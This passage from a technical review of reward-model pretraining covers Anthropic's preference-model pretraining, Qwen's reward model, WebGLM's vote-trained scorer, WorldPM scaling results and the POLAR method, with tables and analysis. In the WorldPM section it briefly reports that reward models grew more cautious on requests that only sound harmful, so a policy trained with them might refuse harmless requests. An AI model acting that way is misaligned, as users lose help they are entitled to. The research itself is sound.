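If α is between 0 and 1, the amount saved grows with the fine-tuning dataset but becomes a smaller share of that dataset, as in the example above. PMP's benefits may follow a similar law, but Askell and colleagues did not fit one.

### A faster start or a higher final accuracy?

If a model with PMP is more accurate after training on a few comparisons, it might just reach the same final accuracy sooner than a model without PMP. In that case, a developer with enough money could skip PMP and collect more comparisons. Or it might level off at a higher accuracy, which a model without PMP would not reach with any number of comparisons.

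Askell and colleagues reported that PMP significantly improved sample efficiency and "often improves the asymptotic performance", meaning the accuracy a model would eventually reach. The evidence for improved sample efficiency is stronger. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they found the clearest improvements with fewer than roughly 10,000 pairs.

Their datasets were probably too small to show the final accuracy. The summary dataset had 64,000 training pairs, and on Bai and colleagues' curve, accuracy is still rising by a point per doubling of the data at 80,000 pairs. The two datasets differ, but a lead after 64,000 pairs could still shrink or disappear with more data. On the Ethics datasets, the researchers made four passes through the training data, so the last part of those curves partly reflects repetition. A better test would keep training both models on new comparisons until they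 stopped improving.

### Why would votes on programming answers help a model judge summaries?

PMP on Stack Exchange answers helped the model judge summaries of Reddit posts, even though the two kinds of text have little in common. PMP on Reddit comments and on Wikipedia edits also transferred to various fine-tuning datasets. Since people prefer text for different reasons in each source, the model probably learned something general from all three, such as how to recognize text that is wrong, confused or off topic. If so, fine-tuning on summaries would only have to set how much each of these flaws counts.

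This would also fit the finding that pretraining on binarized labels transferred better than pretraining on ranked pairs. Askell and colleagues compared this to language models that improve at many tasks after fine-tuning on a wide variety of simple ones.

Part of the gain could simply reflect how little training the models without PMP get at scoring text. They start fine-tuning with a new reward head and have never had to summarize a text's quality in their last hidden state. With 500 pairs, they get only about 16 updates to learn this. The researchers used the same small fraction of the pretraining learning rate with and without PMP, and a higher rate might have helped the models without PMP catch up.

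Replacing the head with a newly initialized one after PMP would test part of this explanation. If most of the gain remained, it would have to come from the rest of the network. The results for small models already count against the head as the main cause, because a small model should also benefit from a pretrained head.

### Why did small models gain so little?

Askell and colleagues did not test a cause, but at least two are plausible. A small model may learn mostly shallow features from web votes, such as length or the presence of code, which are of little use for judging summaries or moral questions. During fine-tuning, it may also forget more of what it learned from PMP than a larger one would. Bai and colleagues cite research showing that larger models are much less prone to this forgetting.

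The power law from Hernandez and colleagues suggests that a threshold isn't needed to explain why small models show no noticeable gain. If β is positive, the effective data transferred falls steadily as models get smaller, and at some size the gain becomes too small to notice. With model sizes spaced a factor of three to five apart, a steady decline could easily look like a threshold. Askell and colleagues wrote that the effect seemed to grow with model size.

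The tests may also have contributed to the threshold of about 1 billion parameters. With 500 pairs, a very small model might do little better than guessing on some of these datasets with or without PMP, which would leave no gain to measure. Bai and colleagues later trained reward models of all seven sizes on the summary comparisons and found a fairly sharp change in behavior between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. All of those models had gone through PMP, so PMP can't explain the change. They suggest the change may be related to the 6-billion-parameter model that generated the summaries. The threshold may therefore partly reflect one of the seven datasets.

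Most reward models compared in recent studies have more than 1 billion parameters, so the threshold matters less now than it did in 2021. It could still matter to a developer who wants a very small reward model to keep running costs low. The 2021 models were much weaker for their size than current ones, so a modern model with fewer than 1 billion parameters might benefit from preference-model pretraining.

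### Anthropic's first RLHF chatbots

Bai and colleagues report no reward model that skipped PMP, so their results don't show what it added.

They also had far more human feedback than the 2021 experiments. Crowdworkers talked with the models and chose between two responses at each turn, which produced 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Most of the paper's results use about 140,000 of these. The gain from PMP had already shrunk at 5,000 pairs, so with 28 times as many, PMP may have made little difference to accuracy.

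PMP may have been more useful early in the project, when the team had few comparisons. Bai and colleagues used an early reward model to choose the best of several responses, usually 16. They then showed the chosen responses to crowdworkers to collect the next batch of comparisons. A better early reward model would have chosen better responses and improved the later data. But the team already had a base dataset of 86,000 comparisons for training even that early model.

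The researchers did not present PMP as crucial. When they compared their method with those of other labs, they wrote that the only essential steps were collecting human feedback, training a reward model on it and running reinforcement learning.

### Qwen's accuracies before and after fine-tuning

The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) gives a reward model's accuracy on seven test sets after PMP and again after preference fine-tuning on Qwen's own human comparisons. Two are Qwen's own, and the other five come from public data: Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons in two versions, OpenAI's summary comparisons, Stanford's SHP (comparisons based on Reddit votes) and PRM800K (human judgments of steps in mathematical solutions).

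| Test set | After PMP | After fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Helpful-base | 62.68 | 74.78 | +12.10 |
| Qwen Helpful-online | 61.62 | 69.71 | +8.09 |
| Anthropic Helpful-base | 76.52 | 73.98 | −2.54 |
| Anthropic Helpful-online | 65.43 | 64.57 | −0.86 |
| OpenAI summaries | 69.60 | 69.99 | +0.39 |
| Stanford SHP | 60.05 | 60.10 | +0.05 |
| OpenAI PRM800K | 70.59 | 70.52 | −0.07 |

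These figures show the effect of fine-tuning, not of PMP. Measuring PMP's effect would require a third model, fine-tuned on the same human comparisons directly from the pretrained checkpoint. If that model also reached about 75% on Qwen's Helpful-base set, PMP would have saved no human feedback on that set.

The table suggests that a reward model keeps most of what it learned in PMP when it is fine-tuned on one developer's comparisons. Accuracy on the five public sets fell by at most 2.5 points and barely changed on three. A reward model fine-tuned without PMP might have done much worse on these sets. If so, PMP's main benefit would be on material that the fine-tuning data doesn't cover, and the 2021 tests would not have measured it because they used held-out examples from the fine-tuning datasets.

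Qwen's developers say that the PMP model generalized well to "out-of-distribution data", meaning data unlike its training data, but their description of the reward model does not name the sources of the PMP comparisons. The PMP model scored 76.5% on Anthropic's Helpful-base set and 62.7% on Qwen's equivalent. On Bai and colleagues' curve, a 52-billion-parameter model reaches only about 71.5% after training on 80,000 of Anthropic's own helpfulness comparisons. That curve also covers comparisons outside the Helpful-base set, which may be harder. Another possible explanation for the gap is that Qwen's PMP data included Anthropic's public training comparisons, in which case the high score would not be evidence of generalization.

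### Forum votes as a replacement for human feedback

Liu, Lai and colleagues (2023) relied more heavily on votes in *WebGLM*, a system that searches the web and answers questions with citations. They trained its reward model, which they call a scorer, on "thumbs-up" votes from online forums. They added no human comparisons afterwards, so the votes replaced human feedback rather than reducing the amount needed.

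They cleaned the vote data more aggressively than Askell and colleagues. They used only questions with at least eight answers that each had more than three votes. Because an early version of the scorer preferred long answers, they cut every answer to the median length for its question and discarded any shorter than half the median. They then paired answers more than five places apart in the vote ranking, since scorers trained on closely ranked answers had performed poorly. This left 249,000 pairs from 93,000 questions.

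The scorer had 6 billion parameters and started from a language model fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts. It overfit quickly, even after the researchers froze the first 70% of its layers. It matched the votes on 59.6% of pairs of answers from ELI5, a Reddit community where people explain things in simple terms. The same kind of model trained on about 192,000 ELI5 pairs, with looser filtering, reached 56.8%. Better filtering may have helped more than training on ELI5 data, though the scorer's cleaned dataset was also somewhat larger.

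Liu and colleagues also measured whether the scorer improved the system's answers. Human evaluators rated the answers it gave to 272 questions with and without the scorer. The average rating for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 2.757 to 2.810, and the share of answers rated truthful rose from 97.0% to 99.8%. The share rated objective, meaning based only on the retrieved sources, fell from 96.1% to 94.3%. These changes are small, but the answers were already good without the scorer, so there was little room for improvement.

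This is evidence that web votes alone can train a useful reward model, at least for factual questions much like those on the forums. It doesn't show how many human comparisons the votes could replace, because the researchers did not fine-tune the scorer on human comparisons or test it against one trained on them.

### Did PMP lead to better policies?

Askell and colleagues did not train any policies with their reward models. They expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion to the reward model's accuracy, because a policy can hardly learn to produce good responses if its reward model can't recognize them. But in later PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models with quite different benchmark scores produced policies of about the same quality. PMP could therefore help a reward model reach a given accuracy with thousands fewer comparisons and still not improve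 the policy.

Both Anthropic and Qwen trained successful policies with reward models that had gone through PMP. Crowdworkers preferred the responses of Anthropic's best policy to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, and annotators preferred Qwen's policy after reinforcement learning to its SFT checkpoint. Neither team trained a second policy for comparison with a reward model that had skipped PMP. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* made such a comparison in 2025 and found that pretraining the reward model improved the policy, but its pretraining method was different and needs no human votes.

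## Does preference-model pretraining keep helping with more data and larger models?

Askell and colleagues measured how PMP changes the need for human comparisons, but not how its effect changes with more web comparisons. In May 2025, Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, published a much larger test. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparison pairs from Stack Exchange, and called the resulting reward models WorldPM, for World Preference Modeling. They also fine-tuned reward models with and without this pretraining and used two of them to train a policy, a comparison that the earlier work on votes did not include.

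### Which forum's votes work best?

The researchers first collected 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each set and tested it without further fine-tuning.

PPE, one of their benchmarks, has two parts. The human part comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. The objective part uses questions with checkable answers. In RMB, another benchmark, GPT-4 made most of the judgments and people verified them. The table also includes ArmoRM, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters.

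| Benchmark | Stack Exchange | Its mathematics board only | Reddit | Quora | ArmoRM, for reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| PPE, human part | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| PPE, objective part | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 64.3 |

Stack Exchange beat the better of the other two forums by 2.6 to 11.6 points on every benchmark. Askell and colleagues had used only about 50 hand-picked Reddit communities, so a more selective Reddit dataset might have done better.

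Models trained only on the mathematics board scored nearly as well as those trained on all of Stack Exchange, and better on RM-Bench. Models trained only on Stack Overflow, the programming board, or only on the 170 or so remaining boards got similar scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences carry over from one subject to another. But all these boards share a voting system and similar rules about what counts as a good answer, so the result may show that Stack Exchange's standards transfer well to chatbot answers. The weaker results from Reddit and Quora suggest that some communities' standards transfer less well.

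### Should a developer filter the votes?

The researchers at first assumed that forum votes were noisy and tried to clean them. They scored each pair of answers with an existing 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward model and removed the pair if the answer with fewer votes scored higher. This raised the RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4 for Quora data, but only from 84.4 to 84.9 for Stack Exchange data.

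They then trained models on the pairs the filter removed. These models got only about 24% of RM-Bench right, so they usually scored the worse answer higher. Reversing all their choices would have given about 76% accuracy, as good as that of models trained on the pairs the filter kept.

The same result would appear if every vote were a coin toss, so it doesn't prove that the removed votes were wrong. Keeping only the pairs whose votes match the filtering model's predictions leaves a dataset labeled with those predictions, and the removed pairs have the opposite labels. The large gain on Quora may therefore come mostly from copying the filtering model. Wang and colleagues left their data unfiltered for much the same reason, since they wanted WorldPM to learn from people's votes.

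Qwen's documentation for the 72-billion-parameter model gives a further argument for using unfiltered votes. A language model has to learn a lot about language to predict the next word well, even though each word is a small piece of evidence. Similarly, a model that could predict 90% of votes would have to learn a lot about what people value. The comparison is reasonable, but votes also depend on chance, such as which answer appeared first, so even a perfect judge of quality might not predict 90% of them.

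### Three patterns as training continued

For the main experiment, the researchers measured the Bradley–Terry loss during training on twelve test sets, which they sorted into three groups. In adversarial tests, the worse answer looks good but contains a planted error, goes off topic or leaves something out. Objective tests cover coding, mathematics, science and instruction following, where answers can be checked. Subjective tests record the preferences of Chatbot Arena visitors, HelpSteer2's trained annotators and GPT-4.

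| Tests | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3) | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Objective (6) | No improvement on any | Falls slightly on two, rises on some harder ones | Falls on all six |
| Subjective (3) | No steady fall | No steady fall | No steady fall |

On the adversarial tests, the loss fell as a power law:

loss = a × (number of pairs)^(−b)

Under this formula, each doubling of the data reduces the loss by the same percentage. If one doubling cut the loss by 5%, going from 1 million to 15 million pairs would cut it by about 18%, and cutting it by another 18% would take more than 200 million pairs.

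Wang and colleagues call the objective result "emergent", meaning that the ability appears only in larger models. They tested only three model sizes, with a tenfold gap between the two largest, so it is hard to tell whether the change was sudden or gradual. Testing a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model would have helped. Still, the 72-billion-parameter model clearly learned something about correctness from 15 million votes that the smallest model did not.

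A reward model's loss can rise even if it doesn't pick the wrong answer more often. Suppose a model gets 70% of pairs right, and its scores for the two answers in a pair always differ by 1. Its average loss is 0.61. If training widens every difference to 3 without changing any of the model's choices, the loss rises to 0.95 because the model is now more confident in its mistakes. This could explain some of the rising losses on hard tests.

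Safety did not improve steadily either. The models kept or improved their ability to judge responses to truly harmful requests, but later in training their loss rose on requests that only sound harmful, such as questions about weapons in a video game. The researchers think the models had become more cautious. A policy trained with such a reward model might refuse more harmless requests.

### Does style explain the subjective results?

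The researchers suspected that scores on their subjective tests depended partly on the judges' style preferences. A judge who likes long, heavily formatted answers will often disagree with a reward model that has learned to ignore length, even if the model has become better at recognizing useful content.

To test this, they measured four features of each response: its length and its numbers of Markdown lists, headers and bold passages. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two responses by their sum. A 300-token response compared with a 100-token one gets (300 − 100) / (300 + 100) = 0.5, before a final normalization. They then predicted the judge's choice from a combined score:

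combined score = α × (difference in reward) + β × (differences in style)

They fitted the weights to the test's own labels. The style terms account for the judge's preference for length and formatting, so the comparison between reward models depends more on content. For the uncorrected version, they set β to zero but still fitted α. Because α can shrink scores that are too far apart, overconfidence alone should not affect either version much.

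The correction had a large effect on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 judgments, and the effect grew with model size and training. After the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, except on GPT-4's judgments, where it remained slightly behind. But the loss still did not fall with more training. Style therefore seems to explain why the larger model looked no better, but not why more votes failed to help. The HelpSteer2 results are further evidence that style is not the whole explanation, since the correction barely changed them and the loss did not fall there either. Wang and colleagues leave the question open, but suspect that forum users and the judges also disagree about qualities that nobody has measured.

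Other results support the claim that WorldPM relies less on style as it grows. On held-out Stack Exchange pairs, its choices correlated with length more strongly than the voters' choices did, but the gap tended to shrink with more training and larger models.

The researchers also had the reward models pick the best of 256 responses from a small Qwen policy. The chosen responses became shorter with more training. On Arena Hard, where a language model judges the answers and is instructed to value concise ones, the 72-billion-parameter model's results improved up to about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is instructed only to pick the best output from a human perspective, its results peaked at 0.6 million pairs. The same reward model can seem to keep improving or to get worse with more training, depending on the judge's instructions.

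Some of the human judgments are also wrong. In one Chatbot Arena example, a user asked for a proof or disproof of the claim that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The user preferred an answer that claimed to prove it. The other answer gave a counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13), and WorldPM scored it higher, at 0.76 against −1.84. The researchers chose this example, so it does not show how common such errors are.

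### A sudden drop in the loss

The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model suddenly dropped at about 12.6 million pairs. The gradients, which determine the direction and size of each update, spiked at the same moment and then quickly returned to normal. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences.

The drop appeared once, in a single run. It could come from a change in the mix of questions or from an unstable update that happened to improve the model. It is not the drop that often appears when a model starts a second pass through its data, because the model trained on each pair only once. Repeating the run with the data in a different order would show whether the drop returns at the same point.

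The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints from 5, 10 and 15 million pairs and compared the results. Substantial gains had already appeared at 5 million, long before the drop. More pairs generally helped further, most consistently on objective tests, while the subjective results fluctuated. The checkpoints are too far apart to isolate any effect of the drop.

### Fine-tuning with and without WorldPM

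The researchers fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) and a collection from the RLHFlow project (about 800,000). They started either from WorldPM or directly from Qwen2.5. The paper describes all three as human preference datasets, but a language model supplied UltraFeedback's ratings.

RM-Bench's coding questions show the typical pattern. These are the accuracies of the 72-billion-parameter reward models after the style correction:

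| Fine-tuning pairs | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM | Gain in points | Gain as the paper reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 60.75 | 69.30 | 8.55 | 14.08% |
| 100,000 | 67.32 | 70.18 | 2.86 | 4.23% |
| 800,000 | 72.15 | 73.46 | 1.31 | 1.82% |

The paper reports gains relative to the score without WorldPM, so the "14% gain" here is an increase of 8.55 percentage points. The gains above 5% that the abstract claims on many tests are also relative.

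Training on 7,000 pairs with WorldPM gave a higher score on this test than training on 100,000 pairs without it. The datasets also differ in quality and subject, so this result doesn't show that WorldPM reduced the data needed by 93,000 pairs.

The coding result is among the largest, so averaging the changes by category gives a more complete picture of the 18 accuracy tests the researchers report for each combination of model and dataset. The figures below are in percentage points, after the style correction.

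| Tests | 7B, 7K pairs | 7B, 100K | 7B, 800K | 72B, 7K pairs | 72B, 100K | 72B, 800K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (8) | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.6 | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Adversarial (3) | +4.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Subjective (3) | +1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Safety (4) | +2.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| All 18 | +2.6 | +1.2 | +1.3 | +3.3 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
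| Tests that fell | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

The larger model gained more from WorldPM than the smaller one when there were few fine-tuning pairs. With 800,000 pairs, it gained only 0.3 points on average, less than the smaller model did, and seven of its 18 scores fell. A developer with a 72-billion-parameter model and that much preference data would have little reason to run PMP for accuracy alone.

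Most of the drops are small. With 800,000 pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model lost 1.6 points on RM-Bench's mathematics, 1.3 on one of its safety tests and 1.2 on its chat test. With 100,000 pairs, the same model lost 1.5 points on RewardBench's Chat Hard. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.3 points, on RewardBench's Safety, for the 7-billion-parameter model with 100,000 pairs. The researchers report one run for each combination, so changes of about a point could be due to chance.

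Some of the adversarial losses probably come from the fine-tuning itself, which seems to have overwritten part of what the model learned from the votes. Before fine-tuning, WorldPM scored around 90% on RM-Bench's chat test, where the worse answer contains a planted factual error. The fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter versions scored 79.5% to 84.5%. Mixing some forum pairs into the fine-tuning data might prevent this drop, but the researchers did not try it. Qwen's documentation recommends fine-tuning for best results, which may be poor advice for a developer who mainly wants to catch factual errors.

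The style correction removes part of WorldPM's measured benefit. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 7,000 pairs scored 51.9% on RM-Bench's chat test, hardly better than guessing, and WorldPM raised this to 65.1%. On OffsetBias, another adversarial test, the score rose from 63.8% to 82.4%. In reinforcement learning, a policy receives the raw score with no correction for length, so the uncorrected results may better predict what WorldPM would add. For the largest model and dataset, the average gain is 0.3 points with or without the correction. For the 7-billion-parameter model with 800,000 pairs, the uncorrected gain is 2.4 points.

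The fine-tuned reward models also chose the best of 64 responses from a policy of the same size. WorldPM raised the Arena Hard score in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. The AlpacaEval results with 800,000 pairs were mixed. The 7-billion-parameter model's raw score fell from 53.2 to 51.0, and the 72-billion-parameter model's length-corrected score fell from 57.0 to 55.6.

### Did WorldPM lead to a better policy?

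For the final experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Qwen's own preference data, only one of them starting from WorldPM. They used each to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. They trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value model, instead of PPO. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and the algorithm rewards each one according to how far its score is above or below the group's average.

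| Test of the policy | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house mathematics | 60.06 | 62.37 | +2.31 |
| In-house coding | 56.63 | 64.51 | +7.88 |
| In-house open questions | 70.32 | 71.42 | +1.10 |
| In-house creative writing | 73.52 | 78.07 | +4.55 |
| In-house instruction following | 61.19 | 66.22 | +5.03 |
| Arena Hard | 91.06 | 93.13 | +2.07 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.56 | 8.62 | +0.06 |
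| AlpacaEval | 90.90 | 91.04 | +0.14 |

The policy improved on all eight tests. The abstract reports in-house gains of 4% to 8%, but this range fits only coding, writing and instruction following, where the figures are percentage points rather than relative gains.

This is the most direct evidence that PMP on human votes can improve a policy. It is also encouraging because Malik and colleagues found that quite large differences in benchmark accuracy often made no difference in PPO. But Wang and colleagues report only one score per policy, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

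Five of the eight tests are Qwen's own, and they show the largest improvements. They can still support a comparison between the two policies, because both answered the same prompts and were judged the same way. But outsiders cannot check the prompts or find out whether Qwen's earlier choices had already adapted to them. The in-house tests also follow Arena Hard's method, so if their judge is given the same instruction to value concise answers, some of the gain may come from WorldPM's preference for shorter responses. The improvements on the public tests were small, partly because the policy already scored above 90 on two of them. A blind human comparison of the two policies' answers would be a better test.

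### Does WorldPM help where developers need it?

WorldPM improved most steadily on questions with a right answer, but as Wang and colleagues point out, these are often the questions that least need a reward model. Developers can reward mathematics and code by checking the result, factual claims by searching for sources, and many other tasks by comparing the response with a reference answer. Reward models are still necessary for subjective qualities, where more votes did not reduce the loss. The researchers expect progress there to come more from better annotation and better ways of modeling preferences than from larger pretraining datasets.

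The WorldPM paper's own results are somewhat more hopeful. After fine-tuning, WorldPM raised accuracy in all six comparisons on Chatbot Arena's human judgments, by 0.6 to 1.9 points, and in all six on RMB's helpfulness judgments. The policy's score on creative writing, which no program can check, also rose by 4.6 points. Training on votes may help a reward model judge subjective quality in a way that shows up only after fine-tuning has adjusted the model to a particular group of judges.

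A reward model that can recognize correct answers is also useful outside exams. For example, it can spot a wrong explanation of an error message even when there is no reference answer to compare it with. The case for more PMP is weakest for a developer whose training prompts nearly all come with tests or answers.

### What have others found since?

No independent team appears to have repeated the scaling experiment. The closest check is *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which found no gain from uncurated pairs and says this "partially aligns" with WorldPM's lack of scaling on subjective tests. In the same paper, a reward model trained on nearly all the popular open preference datasets combined averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

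Differences in the data may explain why these results seem to conflict with WorldPM's success on unfiltered votes, though neither project tested the other's data at full scale. Many of the Skywork pairs contain chatbot responses that language models had labeled, and the developers mixed many sources with different standards. WorldPM used data from one strictly moderated forum. The number of pairs alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a dataset will help.

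The Skywork developers adopted part of WorldPM's training recipe. They increased the batch size from 256 pairs to 10,240 and kept the learning rate constant, which used about 35% less compute and reached the same final accuracy. Wang and colleagues had reported that larger batches gave better results, but they trained every model for 256 updates. The model with the largest batches therefore saw 16 times as many pairs as the one with the smallest, which could explain the difference.

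Other researchers have used WorldPM mainly for comparison. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* includes the version fine-tuned on UltraFeedback as a baseline. Researchers have since also looked for cheaper or more plentiful training signals. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on feedback from real conversations with chatbots, and its 8-billion-parameter model consistently beat its 4-billion-parameter one. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary web text without any votes.

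Few people seem to use the published model directly. In June 2026, Qwen's download page for the model showed 18 downloads in the previous month. The Hugging Face page for Wang and colleagues' paper listed five models that cite it, probably including the four that Qwen released. A 72-billion-parameter reward model takes a lot of compute to run, so low use is weak evidence about its quality. Repeating the forum comparison would take much less compute, since it needs only a 7-billion-parameter model and 800,000 pairs from each site.

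## Can a reward model be pretrained without human votes?

WorldPM depended on one strictly moderated forum, Stack Exchange, and few other websites have as many careful judgments. Comparisons that need no human judge would remove this limit. In July 2025, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University described the largest attempt so far to use such comparisons in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. Their method, policy discriminative learning (POLAR), trains a reward model to recognize whether the same language model wrote two texts. No human has to label the texts, because the researchers know which model wrote each one.

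### How POLAR works

The researchers took the opening of a document from a pretraining corpus, up to 1,024 tokens long, and picked two language models at random. The first model wrote two continuations and the second wrote one. One of the first model's continuations became the reference. The reward model reads the prompt, the reference and a candidate together, and learns to give the first model's other continuation a higher score than the second model's:

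loss = −log σ(r(p, A₁, A₂) − r(p, A₁, B₁))

Here p is the prompt, A₁ is the reference, A₂ is by the same model as A₁, and B₁ is by the other model. The function σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so this is the Bradley–Terry loss, except that it compares responses by authorship instead of quality.

The pool had 184 models: 53 base models, 53 chat models, and 78 training checkpoints of one base model, InternLM3 8B. Base models wrote about 99% of the text. The chat models answered the few prompts that were instructions.

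Human judgment comes in only at the next stage. Company staff ranked three responses to each of 150,000 prompts. In preference fine-tuning, the best response serves as the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst:

loss = −log σ(r(p, best, second) − r(p, best, worst))

The finished reward model needs a reference answer for every prompt. For reinforcement learning, the researchers had GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 write them for 1.25 million prompts. The policy gets a higher reward when its response matches the reference more closely.

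POLAR starts from pretrained InternLM2.5 models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of comparisons, nearly as many as the 4 trillion in its original pretraining. The 2021 PMP stage, by contrast, was less than a tenth as long as pretraining. Training the larger POLAR model on comparisons took 912 GPUs about 175 hours, or 160,000 GPU-hours, and generating the text took more. Fine-tuning took about eight GPU-hours.

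### Why would telling models apart teach a reward?

The argument starts from the same formula that Christian and colleagues used to express the difference between Gemma and Llama as a reward. Here π₀ is the starting policy, and π* is the ideal policy, the one that would maximize the reward under the KL penalty:

r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + c(x)

The reward therefore ranks responses by the ratio of their probability under the ideal policy to their probability under the starting policy, so a model that could estimate this ratio would be a reward model.

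The researchers then average this reward over the ideal policy's responses. Apart from the last term, the result is β times the KL divergence between π* and π₀, and they conclude that a reward model should measure how far apart two policies are. This step is heuristic, because the formula compares two particular policies, one of which is ideal for the task by definition, while POLAR's training task compares random models and never labels either as better. The reward model also has to infer what a whole policy is like from a single response.

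A later proof helps to clarify what the task does teach. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, studied a similar loss for image captions. They showed that an unrestricted model trained to score samples from one distribution above samples from another would learn the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the same reasoning holds for POLAR, the ideal score is roughly:

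score = log(P(candidate | same author as reference) / P(candidate | another author)) + constant

Suppose the models that could have written the reference are four times as likely as the rest of the pool to write a given candidate. That candidate then scores ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than one that both groups are equally likely to write. This score closely resembles the reward formula, with the reference's likely author in place of π* and the rest of the pool in place of π₀. It would be a sensible reward if the reference came from a model worth imitating.

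But the ratio reflects every difference between authors, such as length and formatting. In an extreme example, Li and colleagues trained a scorer to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images, a setup like the human-versus-model pairs of 2021. The scorer got 36% right on a benchmark of image-and-text judgments, worse than guessing, and tended to choose captions that described things not in the image.

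A reward model can also look better than it is by recognizing which model produced each output. *IsoVRBench* (2026) reports that knowing only which two generators made the videos is enough to predict 74% to 78% of the human labels in video preference benchmarks. A text reward model could score well in the same way by recognizing which models are usually better, but this would be of little use when all the responses come from one policy.

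### How much of the gain comes from the reference answer?

The researchers' main accuracy test uses RMB questions whose responses are already ranked. The reward model is given the top response as the reference and must score the second above the third. POLAR's 7-billion-parameter model scored 81.0% on science and technology questions, against 54.8% for the baseline in the paper's headline comparison, and 85.5% on creative writing, against 57.9%. On average, it beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback by 5.8 points.

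The baselines normally score a response without a reference. The researchers also tested them with the reference in the prompt, and report each baseline's better result. Adding the reference usually lowered accuracy, which is unsurprising because these models had never learned to use one. However, one baseline reached 60.7% on the science questions with a reference, so the gap there may be closer to 20 points than 26.

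In ablations that allow a fairer comparison, the researchers fine-tuned InternLM2.5 on the same rankings without POLAR pretraining, both with and without a reference. They then used each reward model to train InternLM3 8B Instruct, which averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks before this training.

| Reward model | Preference accuracy, 1.8B | Preference accuracy, 7B | Policy's average, 1.8B | Policy's average, 7B |
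|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference, no pretraining | 63.3 | 70.8 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Reference, no pretraining | 72.6 | 76.5 | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Reference and pretraining | 74.0 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Nearly all of the gain in preference accuracy comes from the reference, which added 9.3 points for the smaller model and 5.7 for the larger one. Pretraining added 1.4 points for the smaller model and subtracted 0.2 for the larger one. The 7-billion-parameter model would therefore have beaten WorldPM by about 6 points even without pretraining.

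The same is true of the two headline categories. Without pretraining, the larger model scored 77.4% on science and 86.8% on creative writing. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of 84 and 76 comparisons, so pretraining probably led to three more correct answers in one category and one fewer in the other. Even a simple similarity score, which compares texts as lists of numbers produced by an OpenAI embedding model, reached 72.9% and 78.1%.

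In reinforcement learning, pretraining improved the policy more than the reference did. Pretraining raised the policy's average by 3.2 points with the smaller reward model and 2.4 with the larger, while the reference added 1.9 and 1.0, respectively. These results, averaged over several random seeds, are the best evidence for POLAR.

Most of this gain came on tests that language models judge. With the larger reward model, pretraining added 6.2 points on general tasks such as Arena Hard and 5.0 on instruction following, but only 0.4 to 1.4 on coding, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. The judges may give higher scores to responses that sound like GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1, which wrote many of the references, and POLAR pretraining trains the reward model to recognize such resemblances.

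However, fine-tuning three policies directly on the same reference answers changed their average scores by only −0.3 to +1.3 points, while reinforcement learning with POLAR raised them by 6.0 to 6.7. The paper tests embedding similarity for preference accuracy but does not train a policy with it as the reward, which would be a useful further test. The ablation also lacks a model trained with the same compute on ordinary next-token prediction, so some of the benefit could come from training on trillions of extra tokens, many of them generated by larger models.

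One of the paper's examples shows how strongly the score depends on the reference. The question is how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference is a single correct sentence. The reward model gave a correct paraphrase −1.3, a correct answer that first listed the letters −6.5, and a short wrong answer −9.5. The gap between the two correct answers (5.2) was larger than the gap between the longer correct answer and the wrong one (3.0). Still, the score reflects more than the number of shared words. When the task was a witty summary of the novel *Dune*, an accurate summary quite different from the reference scored −6.9, above a near-copy of the reference with false details, at −7.7.

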